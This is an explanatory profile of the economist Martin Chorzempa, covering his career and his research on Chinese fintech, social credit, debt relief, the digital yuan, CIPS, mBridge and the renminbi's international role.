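# Martin Chorzempa: career, research and views on China's finance and technology

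## Who is Martin Chorzempa, and how did he come to study China?

Martin Chorzempa is an American researcher who writes about China's financial system and the economic conflict between China and the United States. He is a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), a think tank in Washington that he joined in 2017. His book *The Cashless Revolution* (2022) describes how Chinese technology companies changed how people there pay and borrow. According to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, the Financial Times named it one of the best economics books of the year.

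The book is about fintech, meaning financial services that reach customers through new technology, such as payment by phone or online lending. Chorzempa has also followed China's currency, the renminbi (RMB), also called the yuan, and the Chinese government's attempts to get more foreigners to use it. More recently he has written a good deal on export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require the seller to get a licence first. He studied banks in Europe and America until 2013 and had not planned to work on any of these subjects.

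### A banking researcher in Germany

Chorzempa comes from Bloomington, Minnesota, and earned a degree in finance and international business from the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management in 2011. The Asia Foundation's *2013-2014 Luce Scholar*, a short profile from the time of his move to Beijing, gives the fullest account of his early years. As a student intern he valued subprime mortgage securities, bonds backed by risky American home loans and central to the 2008 crash, and studied how regulation affected banks. He spent the spring of 2010 in Paris, where he wrote a thesis on a financial crisis in fourteenth-century Florence.

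After graduation he went to Germany on a Fulbright Scholarship, a US government grant for study and research abroad. He researched the role of government-owned banks in the financial crisis. The subject was topical in Germany, where several regional banks owned by the federal states had lost heavily on American mortgage securities. He then worked in Berlin for the Association of German Banks, which represents the country's private banks, on European banking regulation and small-business finance.

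In 2012 he also won a George J. Mitchell Scholarship, which funds a year of graduate study in Ireland. Moe (2013), in *From Fulbright to Mitchell*, a notice for the Carlson School, reported that Chorzempa wanted to work at a body such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where he could help make financial crises less likely. The Asia Foundation reported that he hoped to found small lenders in places with few banks and to help developing countries govern fast-growing banking sectors. The second of these goals fits China well enough, but neither Moe nor the foundation reported any particular interest in the country.

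### Beijing, 2013 to 2015

Chorzempa went to China through the Luce Scholars Program, which the Henry Luce Foundation launched in 1974 to give future American leaders some understanding of Asia. According to *Senior is 2013 Luce Scholar* (Nagy, 2013), an article about another member of Chorzempa's class, 15 to 18 people a year receive a stipend, language training and a professional placement, and the programme welcomes applicants who have had limited exposure to Asia.

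Chorzempa's placement was at the China Center for Economic Research at Peking University. Justin Lin Yifu, later chief economist of the World Bank, founded the center in August 1994 to train economists and foster economic reform. The Asia Foundation describes its scholars as influential public intellectuals and policy advisers. The placement put Chorzempa close to people who were debating what to do with China's banks.

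He stayed in China for two years. In a personal essay on the Luce Foundation's website, Chorzempa wrote that he became fluent enough to translate economics books from Mandarin into English and to give talks in Mandarin on monetary policy. He also wrote that his Chinese friends split restaurant bills on Alipay or WeChat, "super-apps" that combine payments with many other services. Foreigners had trouble getting authorised to use them, so he went looking for a cash machine. With a tap on the phone, his friends put their pay into an investment that earned interest immediately, while he queued at a bank. Alipay approved him only on a later visit, and he wrote that until then he had never really felt he fitted in.

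This anecdote, written for general readers, is thin evidence of when he found his subject. *Martin Chorzempa*, an April 2021 witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives a different origin. It traces his expertise in financial innovation to Germany and describes his research in Beijing as a study of financial liberalisation, the loosening of state control over such things as interest rates and lending. Both accounts can be true, because he went to Beijing to study banking reform while phone apps were changing Chinese finance around him.

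His second post in the city was at the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a think tank on economic and financial policy. Wang Haiming, a former newspaper editor, started it in April 2008 as a club of 40 finance experts under the age of 40. CF40 publishes studies, including a yearly report on China's financial system, and has co-organised the Bund Summit in Shanghai since 2019. Jack Ma, the founder of the company behind Alipay, gave his much-discussed speech on Chinese financial regulation at the summit in October 2020, shortly before the authorities halted the company's share sale.

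Whether CF40 is independent depends on how the word is defined. The Forum calls itself "non-governmental, non-profit and independent" on the page for its book series, *China Finance 40 Forum Books*. Chorzempa's publisher, Hachette Book Group, calls it "China's leading independent think tank" in *Martin Chorzempa*. The Review Commission used the same phrase in 2021, which suggests that both took it from a biography supplied by Chorzempa or his employer. *China Finance 40 Forum*, a topic page in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, uses "non-governmental" and "non-profit" but omits "independent".

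The Forum's founding chairman was Chen Yuan, who at the time ran the China Development Bank, a very large state lender. In early 2021 the Forum's advisers included Yi Gang, then governor of China's central bank. Although it is not a government department, the Forum is much closer to power than most American readers would expect of an independent think tank. That closeness was probably useful to a foreigner who wanted to learn how Chinese officials thought about finance.

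### The Peterson Institute

Chorzempa went from Beijing to the Harvard Kennedy School, where he completed a master's degree in public administration in international development in 2017. The degree was closer to the plans he had described in 2013 than to his later career. He also joined PIIE in 2017.

Sources differ on his first title at PIIE. An early, undated byline, Arizent's *Martin Chorzempa*, lists him as both a visiting fellow there and a research assistant at Harvard's Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government. The Review Commission says he joined as a research fellow in 2017 and became a senior fellow in January 2021. The visiting post probably came first and was brief, since the byline still lists him at Harvard. He has been Dennis Weatherstone Senior Fellow since 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, introduced him by that title. PIIE created the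 endowed position in the 1990s in honour of a former chief executive of JP Morgan.

PIIE began as a project of the economist C. Fred Bergsten, an assistant secretary at the US Treasury under President Carter. In May 1980 he wrote to the German Marshall Fund (GMF), an American foundation that supports transatlantic cooperation. Influential politicians in America and Europe were then considering limits on imports, and Bergsten argued that no American centre was doing the necessary thinking about the international economy. According to *Building New Institutions*, GMF's history of the grant, the board hesitated. Its largest gifts had been about $400,000, and Bergsten wanted several million dollars over five years, more than a fifth of everything the fund gave away. The board eventually agreed, and the institute opened in November 1981. It later took the name of its founding chairman, Peter G.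 Peterson, who had been President Nixon's commerce secretary. Its money now comes from foundations, companies, individuals, publications and its endowment.

PIIE grew out of concern about trade barriers. Chorzempa has spent much of his time there studying newer barriers, which the United States imposes for national security reasons. His years in Beijing were also relevant to PIIE's work because it has held conferences with CF40, including one in 2018 on US-China economic relations.

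Chorzempa's work as a scholar at a Washington think tank includes advising Congress. He first appeared before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2021. Congress created the commission in October 2000, and its task is to "monitor, investigate, and submit to Congress an annual report" on what trade and economic relations with China mean for US national security, according to its *China Bulletin* (2026). It can recommend laws but not pass them. Chorzempa returned on 16 April 2026 for a hearing on China's commodity derivatives markets, where his statement, *Testimony of Martin Chorzempa before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026), dealt with the international use of the renminbi.

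He also writes for a wider public. The Wire China, a business magazine, lists him as a columnist, and newspapers regularly quote him, as the South China Morning Post did in a 2026 article on American sanctions and the dollar.

### Six policy briefs

PIIE's policy briefs are the easiest way to see how his interests changed. These are short papers on current questions, usually with a recommendation, for readers including officials and journalists as well as economists. Cause IQ's *Program areas at PIIE*, an entry in a database of American nonprofits, counts 20 policy briefs, 15 working papers and 93 blog posts in one year, all intended to reach the widest possible audience. RePEc's *Martin Chorzempa*, his page in a large online catalogue of economics papers, lists six briefs under his name.

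| Year | Subject | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China's need for better data on consumers' credit | none |
| 2018 | China's social credit system and privacy | Paul Triolo, Samm Sacks |
| 2021 | China's part in resolving developing countries' debts | Adnan Mazarei |
| 2023 | What US chip controls on China do for and to Korean firms | none |
| 2024 | The growth of US economic sanctions on China | Mary E. Lovely, Yuting (Christine) Wan |
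| 2025 | China's efforts to rival Western financial predominance | Lukas Spielberger |

His two 2018 briefs are about life inside China and what lenders and the state know about ordinary people. In 2021 he turned to China's dealings with other countries, and since 2023 his briefs have been about economic conflict. The change is less clean than it looks in the table, because his book on Chinese payments came out in 2022. Academic economists have made little use of the briefs. RePEc's automatic count, which so far covers only a minority of works, lists one citing paper for each of the first five briefs and none for the latest. Papers for officials seldom collect many citations, so the count is a poor guide to whether anyone in government read them.

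### The 2021 brief on debt

Unlike the others, the brief with the economist Adnan Mazarei concerns neither fintech nor American policy, and it comes closest to what Chorzempa said in 2013 he wanted to do. The Covid-19 pandemic had left many poorer countries struggling to repay foreign loans. A large part of that money had come from China, much of it through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. In *Improving China's participation in resolving developing-country debt problems*, Chorzempa and Mazarei (2021) report that the countries most in need of help owed China more than $100 billion, or 57 percent of their debt to official creditors (other governments and their agencies). That share excludes debt to private lenders such as bondholders.

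A share of that size matters because when one lender forgives part of a loan, the debtor has more money to repay the others. Each lender therefore gains by waiting for the others to go first, and the debtor may get no relief for years. The Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, exists to avoid this problem by having its members negotiate together. But China, the largest creditor, is not a member, so the members have reason to fear that any relief they grant will go to pay off Chinese loans.

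Chorzempa and Mazarei proposed creditor committees in which China would negotiate alongside the other lenders. The Group of Twenty (G20), the forum of the largest economies, had already let the poorest countries temporarily suspend their debt payments in 2020. It then agreed on the Common Framework, a debt restructuring procedure that provided for such committees. Chorzempa and Mazarei found the procedure too narrow because it was open only to low-income countries that had qualified for the suspension, and its committees included only official creditors. They wanted the G20 to extend the approach, above all to middle-income countries in trouble.

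Events have supported part of the argument. In June 2023 Zambia reached a deal in principle on $6.3 billion of debt with a group of governments led by China and France, which agreed to spread repayment over about 20 years. Global Neighbours' *China Joins Effort to Avert Sovereign Debt Crisis* describes the deal as the first major relief for any developing country under the Common Framework. China could evidently help lead a creditor committee without joining the Paris Club. A Chinese scholar told researchers at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, that it was "futile" to keep arguing about membership because Beijing already followed most of the Club's terms through the G20.

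Critics still complained that China was slow in these negotiations, and some suspected it was stalling. Zambia's deal is good evidence that committees that include China can produce debt relief. But the Common Framework already covered Zambia, so the deal has little bearing on the middle-income debtors, for whom Chorzempa and Mazarei most wanted the rules changed.

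## What did he conclude about China's mobile payments and online lending?

Chorzempa concluded that payment apps had greatly improved Chinese finance, that online lending had needed stricter rules much earlier, and that neither was close to displacing American finance. He started in January 2018 by asking why hundreds of millions of Chinese people still borrowed from expensive informal lenders when companies and the state held plenty of information about them.

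### Credit data and social credit

A bank that knows nothing about an applicant will usually refuse the loan or charge more for it. A credit score helps by estimating from past behaviour how likely the applicant is to repay. In *China Needs Better Credit Data to Help Consumers*, Chorzempa (2018) argued that the records needed to score many such applicants already existed, but lenders could not use them. Laws and politics restricted sharing, companies did not want to help their competitors, and separate computer systems were hard to connect. He wanted public authorities and private firms to work together to open the records, which he expected to lead to fairer loan prices, more consumer spending and more competition between lenders.

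Others made the same complaint. Caixin's *Why China Needs Independent Credit Reporting Agencies* (2017), an opinion piece in a Chinese business magazine, blamed "information islands" on credit bureaus that refused to share. Caixin's *China’s First Centralized Online Personal Credit Database Takes Shape* (2018) reported that online lenders had found people borrowing on several platforms, without the lenders' knowledge, to roll over old debts. The authorities gave eight private companies conditional licences to run credit bureaus, then changed their minds and created a single quasi-public bureau, Baihang, as PERC's *Credit Information Sharing* (2020) recounts.

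Baihang looked like the coordination Chorzempa had asked for, but he reported in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) that the largest data holders, Ant Group (which runs Alipay) and Tencent (which owns WeChat), had refused requests for valuable credit data. He expected Ant to have much less room to refuse in future. Five months later, Ant announced that Huabei, its buy-now-pay-later service with about 500 million users, was complying with the credit reporting rules.

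Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Use and Disuse of FinTech Credit*, found that buy-now-pay-later users on a large platform used the service significantly less after a change in credit reporting policy increased data sharing. This finding is in some tension with Chorzempa's hope that better data would raise consumption. But the study covers only one kind of credit, and a good repayment record may help the same users get a bank loan later.

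In June 2018, in *China's Social Credit System*, Chorzempa and the technology analysts Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks examined a plan the government had published in 2014. The government meant to extend the idea of credit scoring to contract enforcement, food safety, corruption and environmental protection. Officials would combine public and private data on people and organisations, then reward or punish them according to agreed standards of conduct. Chorzempa, Triolo and Sacks (2018) thought many of the goals were laudable and the risks were serious. They believed there was still time to make the system useful and to reduce the odds of "an Orwellian system of social control".

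"Social credit" refers to several different things. Creemers (2018), in *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems*, describes a collection of central and local initiatives, some of them private. In China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018), the legal scholar Jeremy Daum separates financial credit evaluation, much like that in other countries, from government blacklists. Ant's Sesame Credit is a commercial rating that customers choose to join, and AsiaGlobal Online's *China Social Credit System* lists easier car rental among its benefits. Blacklisting is involuntary and can mean a ban from planes and trains.

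By 2021 the official social credit system was still a patchwork. *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German think tank MERICS, found uneven enforcement, little digitisation and a risk of disproportionate punishments. It also found that private technology companies had no part in developing the system. Work on a national law had begun. This was not the all-knowing system that many people feared, but officials need very little data to abuse a blacklist, and Chorzempa had become more critical. When Kuo (2022) interviewed him for The Diplomat in December 2022, in *Fintech and ‘China’s Reinvention of Money’*, he still traced social credit to real problems, such as courts that could not enforce their judgments. But he said the punishments had become "more draconian" and included travel bans on journalists because of their reporting.

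The rules for ordinary financial records have meanwhile become slightly more lenient. According to Caixin's *The Economic Logic Behind China’s Credit Amnesty* (2025), the central bank offered to delete records of overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) from its credit database. The offer covered debts from 2020 to 2025 that borrowers repaid in full by the end of March 2026.

### From cash to super-apps

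Chorzempa (2022) gives the history behind these arguments in *The Cashless Revolution* (PublicAffairs, October). In the early 2000s, large state banks dominated Chinese finance and people paid for most things in cash. The only card network was UnionPay, a state-protected monopoly, according to *China’s Cashless Revolution*, The American Spectator's review of the book. The government kept deposit rates low, often below inflation, so that banks could lend cheaply to projects it favoured, a policy economists call financial repression. Savers had few other places to put their money, and the banks had little reason to treat them well.

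Alibaba created Alipay so that strangers could pay each other on its online marketplace, Taobao, at a time when few Chinese people had credit cards. Alipay could hold a buyer's money until the goods arrived. Jack Ma was unsure whether this was legal and feared arrest, but in January 2004 he phoned his team from the World Economic Forum in Davos and told them to go ahead, according to Asia Sentinel's *Book Review*.

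Regulators mostly left the new companies alone because they were busy rescuing a largely bankrupt banking sector and the payment firms were small. In his 2021 testimony, Chorzempa said regulators considered rules for online payments in 2005 but decided to wait. The first rules and licences came in 2010 and 2011, after scandals over money laundering. The early funding came from foreign investors such as Goldman Sachs and SoftBank, which is evidence that Chinese officials did not plan the industry from the start.

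Smartphones then brought these payments into shops. Tencent already had a huge number of WeChat users, and in 2014 it let them send each other the "red envelopes" of cash that are traditional gifts at the Lunar New Year. Brookings' *China's payments u-turn* puts the number of envelopes at 16 million in the first year and 46 billion in 2017. Each gift left money in someone's WeChat account, and the easiest thing to do with it was spend it. Tencent and Alibaba kept adding services, including taxis, travel and bill payment, until their apps became super-apps.

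### Paying for a bowl of noodles

To accept a card payment for 20 yuan of noodles, a stall needs a card reader and an account with a bank that handles card payments. The reader sends the card details to that bank, which asks the customer's bank for approval through the card network. The customer's bank checks the account and approves the payment. The stallholder later receives the 20 yuan minus fees, including an "interchange" fee that goes to the customer's bank.

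The stallholder can accept Alipay by taping a printed QR code to the counter. This square barcode identifies the stall's account. The customer scans it with a phone, types in 20 yuan and confirms with a password or fingerprint. Alipay takes the money from the customer's balance or linked bank account, credits the stall and notifies both parties. In larger shops, the cashier often scans a code on the customer's phone instead.

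QR payments spare merchants the cost of a card reader, which matters a lot to a stall selling noodles for 20 yuan. Brookings attributes the spread of QR payments largely to this saving, since small merchants had shown little interest in expensive card systems. Alibaba also offered free transactions and better placement on its shopping sites to merchants who used Alipay. The authorities helped by not enforcing a ban on QR payments when Alipay introduced them.

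The technology was fairly ordinary. In *How China got a head start in fintech*, a December 2018 article for MIT Technology Review, Chorzempa pointed out that Japanese supply chains had used QR codes since 1994. Most Alipay and Tencent payments still drew on a digital version of a debit card, so the apps had replaced the plastic card and the card reader but not the bank account. Americans had less reason to switch, because their shops already had card readers and their credit cards came with an interest-free period.

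### Savings, loans and the crackdown

Once people kept money in an app, its owner could offer to invest it. Alipay's fund, Yu'e Bao, paid more than a bank deposit and became the largest mutual fund in the world. Alibaba and Tencent could also use payment records to see how much a small shop was selling, or what someone with no credit history was buying, and lend to customers whom banks thought too risky. Chorzempa advocated a national version of this private system in his credit data brief.

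Zhou Xiaochuan, then governor of the central bank, welcomed the competition and hoped it would force state banks to improve. From 2013 the government let technology companies into lending and investment under lighter rules than banks faced. Chorzempa considers that decision critical to the boom, but he also thinks it left room for a great deal of fraud.

The worst problems were in peer-to-peer (P2P) lending, where websites offered to match savers with borrowers. Thousands of firms entered the business, and some were Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from later ones. The book's prominent example of fraud is Ding Ning's Ezubao. Light regulation is riskier for loans than for payments, because a shopkeeper notices at once when a payment fails, while a bad loan can stay hidden for months. Chinese P2P operators later took their frauds to India, Vietnam and Indonesia.

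The government began to tighten the rules well before its clash with Jack Ma. *China Fintech End of Wild West*, a study by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, describes a gradual shift towards regulation and calls the Ant affair "only the tip of the iceberg". Chorzempa likewise dates the attempt to restore order to 2016. He told the commission that stricter rules on privacy, monopoly and financial risk were already on the way before Ma's 2020 speech at the Bund Summit, and that they were justified. After the speech, the authorities halted Ant's share sale, which would have valued the company at more than $300 billion. In 2023 Ant valued itself at less than $80 billion.

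### What reviewers made of the book

According to MIT News, the columnist Martin Wolf included *The Cashless Revolution* in his Financial Times list of best economics books. The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, also admired the book, but its reviewer called the title "a bit hyperbolic" and found no compelling case that American dominance was at risk. The reviewer recommended the book to policymakers mainly as an argument for light regulation. Chorzempa did support light regulation while the industry was young, but he also defended much of the later tightening.

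In *Smoke and Mirrors*, a China Books Review piece on the book and three others, the reviewer is sceptical of super-apps themselves, attributes WeChat's dominance to protectionism, monopoly and market failure, and argues that Western apps do each job better. Chorzempa partly agrees, and in the book he compares Chinese technology firms to a species that evolved on an isolated island. But protection cannot be the whole explanation, because UnionPay had plenty of it and still lost ground to the phone apps.

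### Has America's domination ended?

The second half of the book's subtitle is "the End of America's Domination of Finance and Technology". Chorzempa (2024) explained why that domination had not ended in� *Why Chinese Fintechs Have Failed to Reshuffle International Finance*, a memo published by Ifri, a French institute for international relations, on 4 March 2024, seventeen months after the book. He began with Ant's 2017 agreement to pay $1.2 billion for MoneyGram, an American money-transfer company with 350,000 locations and licences across the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, objected that Ant would obtain data on Americans, including soldiers sending money home. Ant gave up in January 2018 and later bought WorldFirst, a British firm that closed its American business to keep CFIUS from jeopardising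 the sale.

Other governments also worried about privacy. A super-app records what its users buy and whom they pay, and many countries did not want a Chinese company collecting this information about their citizens. Indonesia let Chinese tourists pay with Chinese apps but would not let the app companies sign up local users. China had kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market, so other countries felt little obligation to open theirs.

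The apps also fitted poorly into markets with different rules and habits. WeChat attracted more than 20 million users in India in 2012, but it needed more memory and mobile data than WhatsApp, and users often had basic phones and expensive connections. By October 2015 it had 6 to 8 million active users. A payment app needs shops that accept it and people who want to pay with it. Ant and Tencent persuaded shops in dozens of countries to accept their apps, but the people paying were mostly Chinese tourists.

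International payments offered less room for improvement because they were already electronic, whereas at home the apps had replaced cash. The dollar was on one side of 88 percent of the world's currency trades, and that volume makes it cheap to use. Ant's newer network, Alipay+, linked foreign payment apps with 88 million merchants, according to the company. Chorzempa thought it worth watching, but noted that the money might still travel through dollar channels behind the scenes.

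Brookings puts more of the responsibility on Beijing, which restricted its technology companies when they seemed ready to expand abroad. The memo also lists the crackdown as a factor, but the timing supports Chorzempa's emphasis on obstacles overseas. Both the MoneyGram deal and WeChat's Indian venture had failed by 2018, two years before Ma's speech.

In 2021 testimony to a congressional commission, under the heading "Disappointing Expansion Abroad", Chorzempa said that only 0.5 percent of Alipay's payments in the year to June 2020 were international. His book makes the same point, though its subtitle overstates his argument. In *Can Chinese Payment Apps Gain Traction Globally?*, an extract from the book that ChinaFile published, he wrote that Chinese fintech would pose a "minimal threat" to American payment companies and the dollar until Chinese firms could build a dominant platform abroad.

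Chorzempa has defended a weaker version of the claim that China's cashless revolution is ending American domination. When Kuo asked him how it was doing so, he answered that ideas now flowed from China to Silicon Valley, where they had inspired Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, but that the United States still had enormous advantages. In MIT Technology Review in 2018, he had instead stressed how much Chinese fintech borrowed from abroad, and doubted that the West would adopt super-apps, partly because American law separates banking from other business. The American Spectator's reviewer found that no American payment app was anywhere close to becoming a super-app, so Chorzempa's claim about ideas rested more on Silicon Valley's ambitions than on anything Americans were using.

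## Does he think China's currency can rival the dollar?

Chorzempa expects foreigners to use the renminbi more, but he doubts it can rival the dollar while the Chinese government restricts the flow of money across its borders. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission this in April 2021, when many in Washington feared that China's new digital currency would threaten the dollar. He repeated it in a 2025 policy brief and gave the commission much the same answer in April 2026.

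### Why a newcomer struggles

Suppose a Saudi oil company lets a Chinese refinery pay in renminbi. The company can buy Chinese goods with the money, but its other suppliers and its lenders probably want dollars, so it has to convert the rest. Banks charge for conversion by selling a currency for more than they pay for it, and the gap is wide when few people trade it. The company may also want to hedge against a fall in the renminbi by fixing a future exchange rate now, but hedging is expensive or unavailable in a small market. Its options for investing renminbi are limited too.

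All this gives the company reasons to ask for dollars, and every company that does so helps keep the renminbi market small. Chorzempa called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" at the 2026 hearing (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Pricing the Future*, 2026). The same choices keep the dollar market large, so it is often cheaper to change renminbi into dollars and then into a third currency than to change it directly. In 2021 Chorzempa pointed out that even Belt and Road loans were mostly in dollars.

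China's capital controls, its limits on moving money in and out of the country, make the problem worse. Investors want to know they can get their money out in a crisis, when a government is most likely to stop them. Chorzempa thinks significantly loosening the controls would help the renminbi more than anything else China could try. He said in 2021 that they were "not going away anytime soon", and they are still in place.

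The process could eventually favour China. Chorzempa cites the economists Gita Gopinath and Jeremy Stein, who found that the renminbi would struggle in the medium term but could become dominant if China's share of world exports pulled far enough ahead of America's. He therefore warns that gains in one use of the currency could set off sudden gains in others.

### The digital yuan

China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, began work on a digital currency in 2014, after a Bitcoin boom, and sped up in 2019, when Facebook announced a global currency called Libra. The result was the e-CNY, a central bank digital currency (CBDC). It is a "retail" CBDC because the public can hold it, while only financial institutions can hold a "wholesale" one.

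Chinese officials presented the e-CNY as digital cash. A bank deposit is a claim on a commercial bank, which can fail, whereas a banknote is a claim on the central bank, which can always print more money. The officials contradicted each other about which kind of claim the e-CNY would be. If it was as safe as a banknote, people might move their savings out of commercial banks.

Chorzempa told the commission in 2021 that the e-CNY "could prove a market flop" because Alipay and WeChat Pay were already so convenient. He saw no added threat to the dollar in the short or medium term, because dollars were already digital and hardly any other country had a digital currency that the e-CNY could connect to. He thought that if China asked another country to use the e-CNY, that country would be less likely to agree than if China offered ordinary renminbi.

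By the end of September 2025, the e-CNY had 225 million personal wallets and had been used for 3.32 billion transactions worth 14.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's digital RMB transactions top 14.2 trillion yuan* (2025). That is only about 15 transactions per personal wallet in more than five years of trials. The average transaction was about 4,300 yuan, which suggests that much of the value came from something other than everyday shopping.

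On 1 January 2026, the central bank changed the e-CNY so that money in a commercial bank's wallet became a deposit at that bank, with interest and deposit insurance. Three weeks later, Chorzempa published a post on PIIE's website with a title that began "China Gives Up on State-Backed Digital Cash" and said America and Europe should pay attention. In his April testimony, he said that the interest was too low to attract foreigners and that the changes seemed intended to protect the banks. The Paypers' *China introduces interest on digital CNY to boost adoption* (2026) gives the rate as 0.05 percent a year, or 5 yuan on a balance of 10,000.

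Others saw more promise in the change. Experts quoted in Central Banking's *China’s interest-bearing CBDC a world first, experts say* thought it would probably increase international use of the renminbi, and the Atlantic Council's *China Digital Currencies* describes "a more mature phase for the digital yuan". OMFIF's *China is running the CBDC experiment the West designed away* (2026), a commentary from a central banking think tank, credits Beijing with finding a way to pay interest without draining deposits from banks, but it adds that a claim on Chinese commercial banks, subject to capital controls, is hard to sell abroad.

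Chorzempa has the stronger argument about foreign demand. The phrase "gives up" is more accurate for the idea of digital cash than for the whole project, which the central bank is still expanding. Li (2026) reported in *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform* that 26 banks joined a new platform for cross-border e-CNY payments in June 2026.

### SWIFT, CIPS and swap lines

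In *Significant, but not systemic* (2025), Chorzempa and Lukas Spielberger, a researcher at a security and diplomacy centre in Brussels, examined China's digital currency and two older projects, a payment system and a set of credit lines. They concluded that none of the three posed a systemic challenge to the dollar, though all of them helped China in its dealings with particular countries.

The payment system is the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which China opened in 2015. Journalists often compare it to SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that most of the world's banks use, but SWIFT only carries messages. When a Thai bank uses SWIFT to tell a Chinese bank to pay a supplier, the banks still need another system to work out what they owe each other (clearing) and to transfer the money (settlement). CIPS does both for payments in renminbi.

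CIPS also has its own messaging service, but only direct participants can use it. Most foreign banks are indirect participants, which send a SWIFT message to a direct participant that makes the payment for them. In March 2024 CIPS had 140 direct and 1,371 indirect participants, so Chorzempa and Spielberger estimated that about 90 percent of participants still relied on SWIFT. By the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报. The number of direct participants had grown by half, but 89 percent of all participants were still indirect.

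In 2021 Chorzempa said he knew of no Chinese alternative to SWIFT that had "gained any ground". That soon looked dated, as daily payments through CIPS rose from less than 400 billion yuan to 689 billion by March 2024, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western governments imposed sanctions. Chorzempa and Spielberger attribute about a third of the increase in renminbi use to Russia's attempts to avoid the dollar. Chorzempa also said in 2021 that overusing sanctions was a greater risk to the dollar than any new form of the renminbi, a claim that fits these events better.

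The credit lines are currency swaps, in which China's central bank lends renminbi to another central bank and takes that country's currency as security. They were originally meant to support trade. Malaysia's central bank, for example, could supply renminbi to a local importer of Chinese goods. China has signed about 40 of these agreements, worth more than half a trillion dollars, but few countries used them for trade. They have mattered more as emergency loans. Since 2012 China has lent over $170 billion to central banks in financial trouble, including Argentina's and Ukraine's. Chorzempa and Spielberger worry that this lending makes the borrowers dependent on Beijing and undermines the International Monetary Fund.

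### The renminbi's share in 2026

In his April 2026 testimony, Chorzempa compared China's 14.6 percent share of the world's exports and imports with several measures of how much people use its currency.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest in the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Currency trades with renminbi on one side | 2% (2013) | 8.5% (April 2025) |
| Currency trades with dollars on one side | 87% (2013) | 89% (April 2025) |
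| Renminbi share of SWIFT payments | 4.7% (2024 peak) | about 3% |
| Renminbi share of China's own trade | 18% (2022) | 28% (first half of 2025) |

Every currency trade involves two currencies, so the shares in the first two rows are out of a total of 200 percent. Scaled to 100 percent, the renminbi's share is 4.25 percent and the dollar's is 44.5 percent. The renminbi's share has grown quickly since 2013, but at the expense of currencies other than the dollar. The renminbi has only 1 percent of the market for interest rate derivatives, which firms use to manage the risk of changing rates, and this is less than the Swedish krona's share.

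After the invasion of Ukraine, the SWIFT figure had nearly doubled from about 2.5 percent before falling back. Chorzempa complained that everybody remembered the rise and ignored the fall. The 28 percent figure covers only trade in goods, according to the central bank's report, 中国人民银行's *人民币国际化报告（2025）* (2025). China and its trading partners settled nearly three quarters of that trade in other currencies.

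### How big is mBridge?

mBridge is a platform on which banks can exchange several central banks' digital currencies directly, without using dollars. It began at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, with China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia joined later. The BIS withdrew in late 2024, around the time Russia was promoting a similarly named "BRICS Bridge" to get around sanctions, though it denies that politics played a part. Chorzempa and Spielberger wrote in 2025 that mBridge's future was in doubt.

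It survived under Chinese leadership, and by November 2025 it had handled 4,047 transactions worth 387.2 billion yuan, or about $55 billion. The average was about 96 million yuan, so these were large transfers between institutions and companies. By comparison, Chorzempa told the commission that CIPS handles "around 1,000 transactions per day".

The figure of 1,000 transactions a day is almost certainly a mistake. His own brief with Spielberger gives about 31,000 a day for March 2024. CIPS handled 689 billion yuan a day, so 1,000 transactions would average nearly 700 million yuan each, while 31,000 would average a more plausible 22 million. The higher figure helps his argument, because all the transactions mBridge had ever processed would then equal about an eighth of the number CIPS handled in one day. Their total value was a little over half of what CIPS handled in a day.

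At the hearing he also said that CHIPS, the main American system for large dollar payments, handles more volume between 9:00 and 9:04 a.m. than mBridge had in its whole history. CHIPS averaged $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, according to Payments Dive (2026). If payments were spread evenly over 24 hours, CHIPS would take about 39 minutes to reach mBridge's $55 billion, which still makes mBridge tiny by comparison. The four-minute figure may refer to the number of transactions, or payments may be concentrated at that hour.

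About 95 percent of the money on mBridge was in renminbi. Chorzempa took this as a sign that the other members used the platform almost entirely to trade with China and hardly at all with each other, rather than as a success for China. But he didn't dismiss mBridge, because outsiders didn't know when in 2025 China had started running it, and the total might have built up in only a few months.

His caution was sensible. *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform’s largest transfers yet* (Wu, 2026) reported that the total had passed 600 billion yuan by late June 2026. It had grown by more than half in about seven months, or roughly 30 billion yuan a month, while CIPS was by then handling about 18 trillion yuan a month.

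### Beijing's retreat on stablecoins

Stablecoins are privately issued digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency. About 98 percent are tied to the dollar, and the Trump administration hopes they will strengthen the dollar's global position. China has banned cryptocurrency business on the mainland since 2021, but in May 2025 Hong Kong passed a law that allowed licensed firms to issue stablecoins. Chorzempa thinks Beijing approved this as a hedge in case relying only on central bank digital currencies was a mistake.

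Ant Group and the online retailer JD.com reportedly lobbied for permission to issue renminbi stablecoins offshore. Shares in companies that might benefit rose sharply. Beijing had wanted a small experiment, and in Chorzempa's view the excitement frightened officials and helped opponents of stablecoins win the argument. Regulators reportedly told Ant and JD.com to pause their plans. In April 2026 Hong Kong licensed two much more conventional applicants, HSBC and a joint venture that includes Standard Chartered.

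His explanation of Beijing's motives is partly guesswork because the debates are closed to outsiders. He expects Beijing to keep its policy unless the stablecoin market, which had stayed at around $300 billion since October 2025, starts growing again.

### What would alarm him

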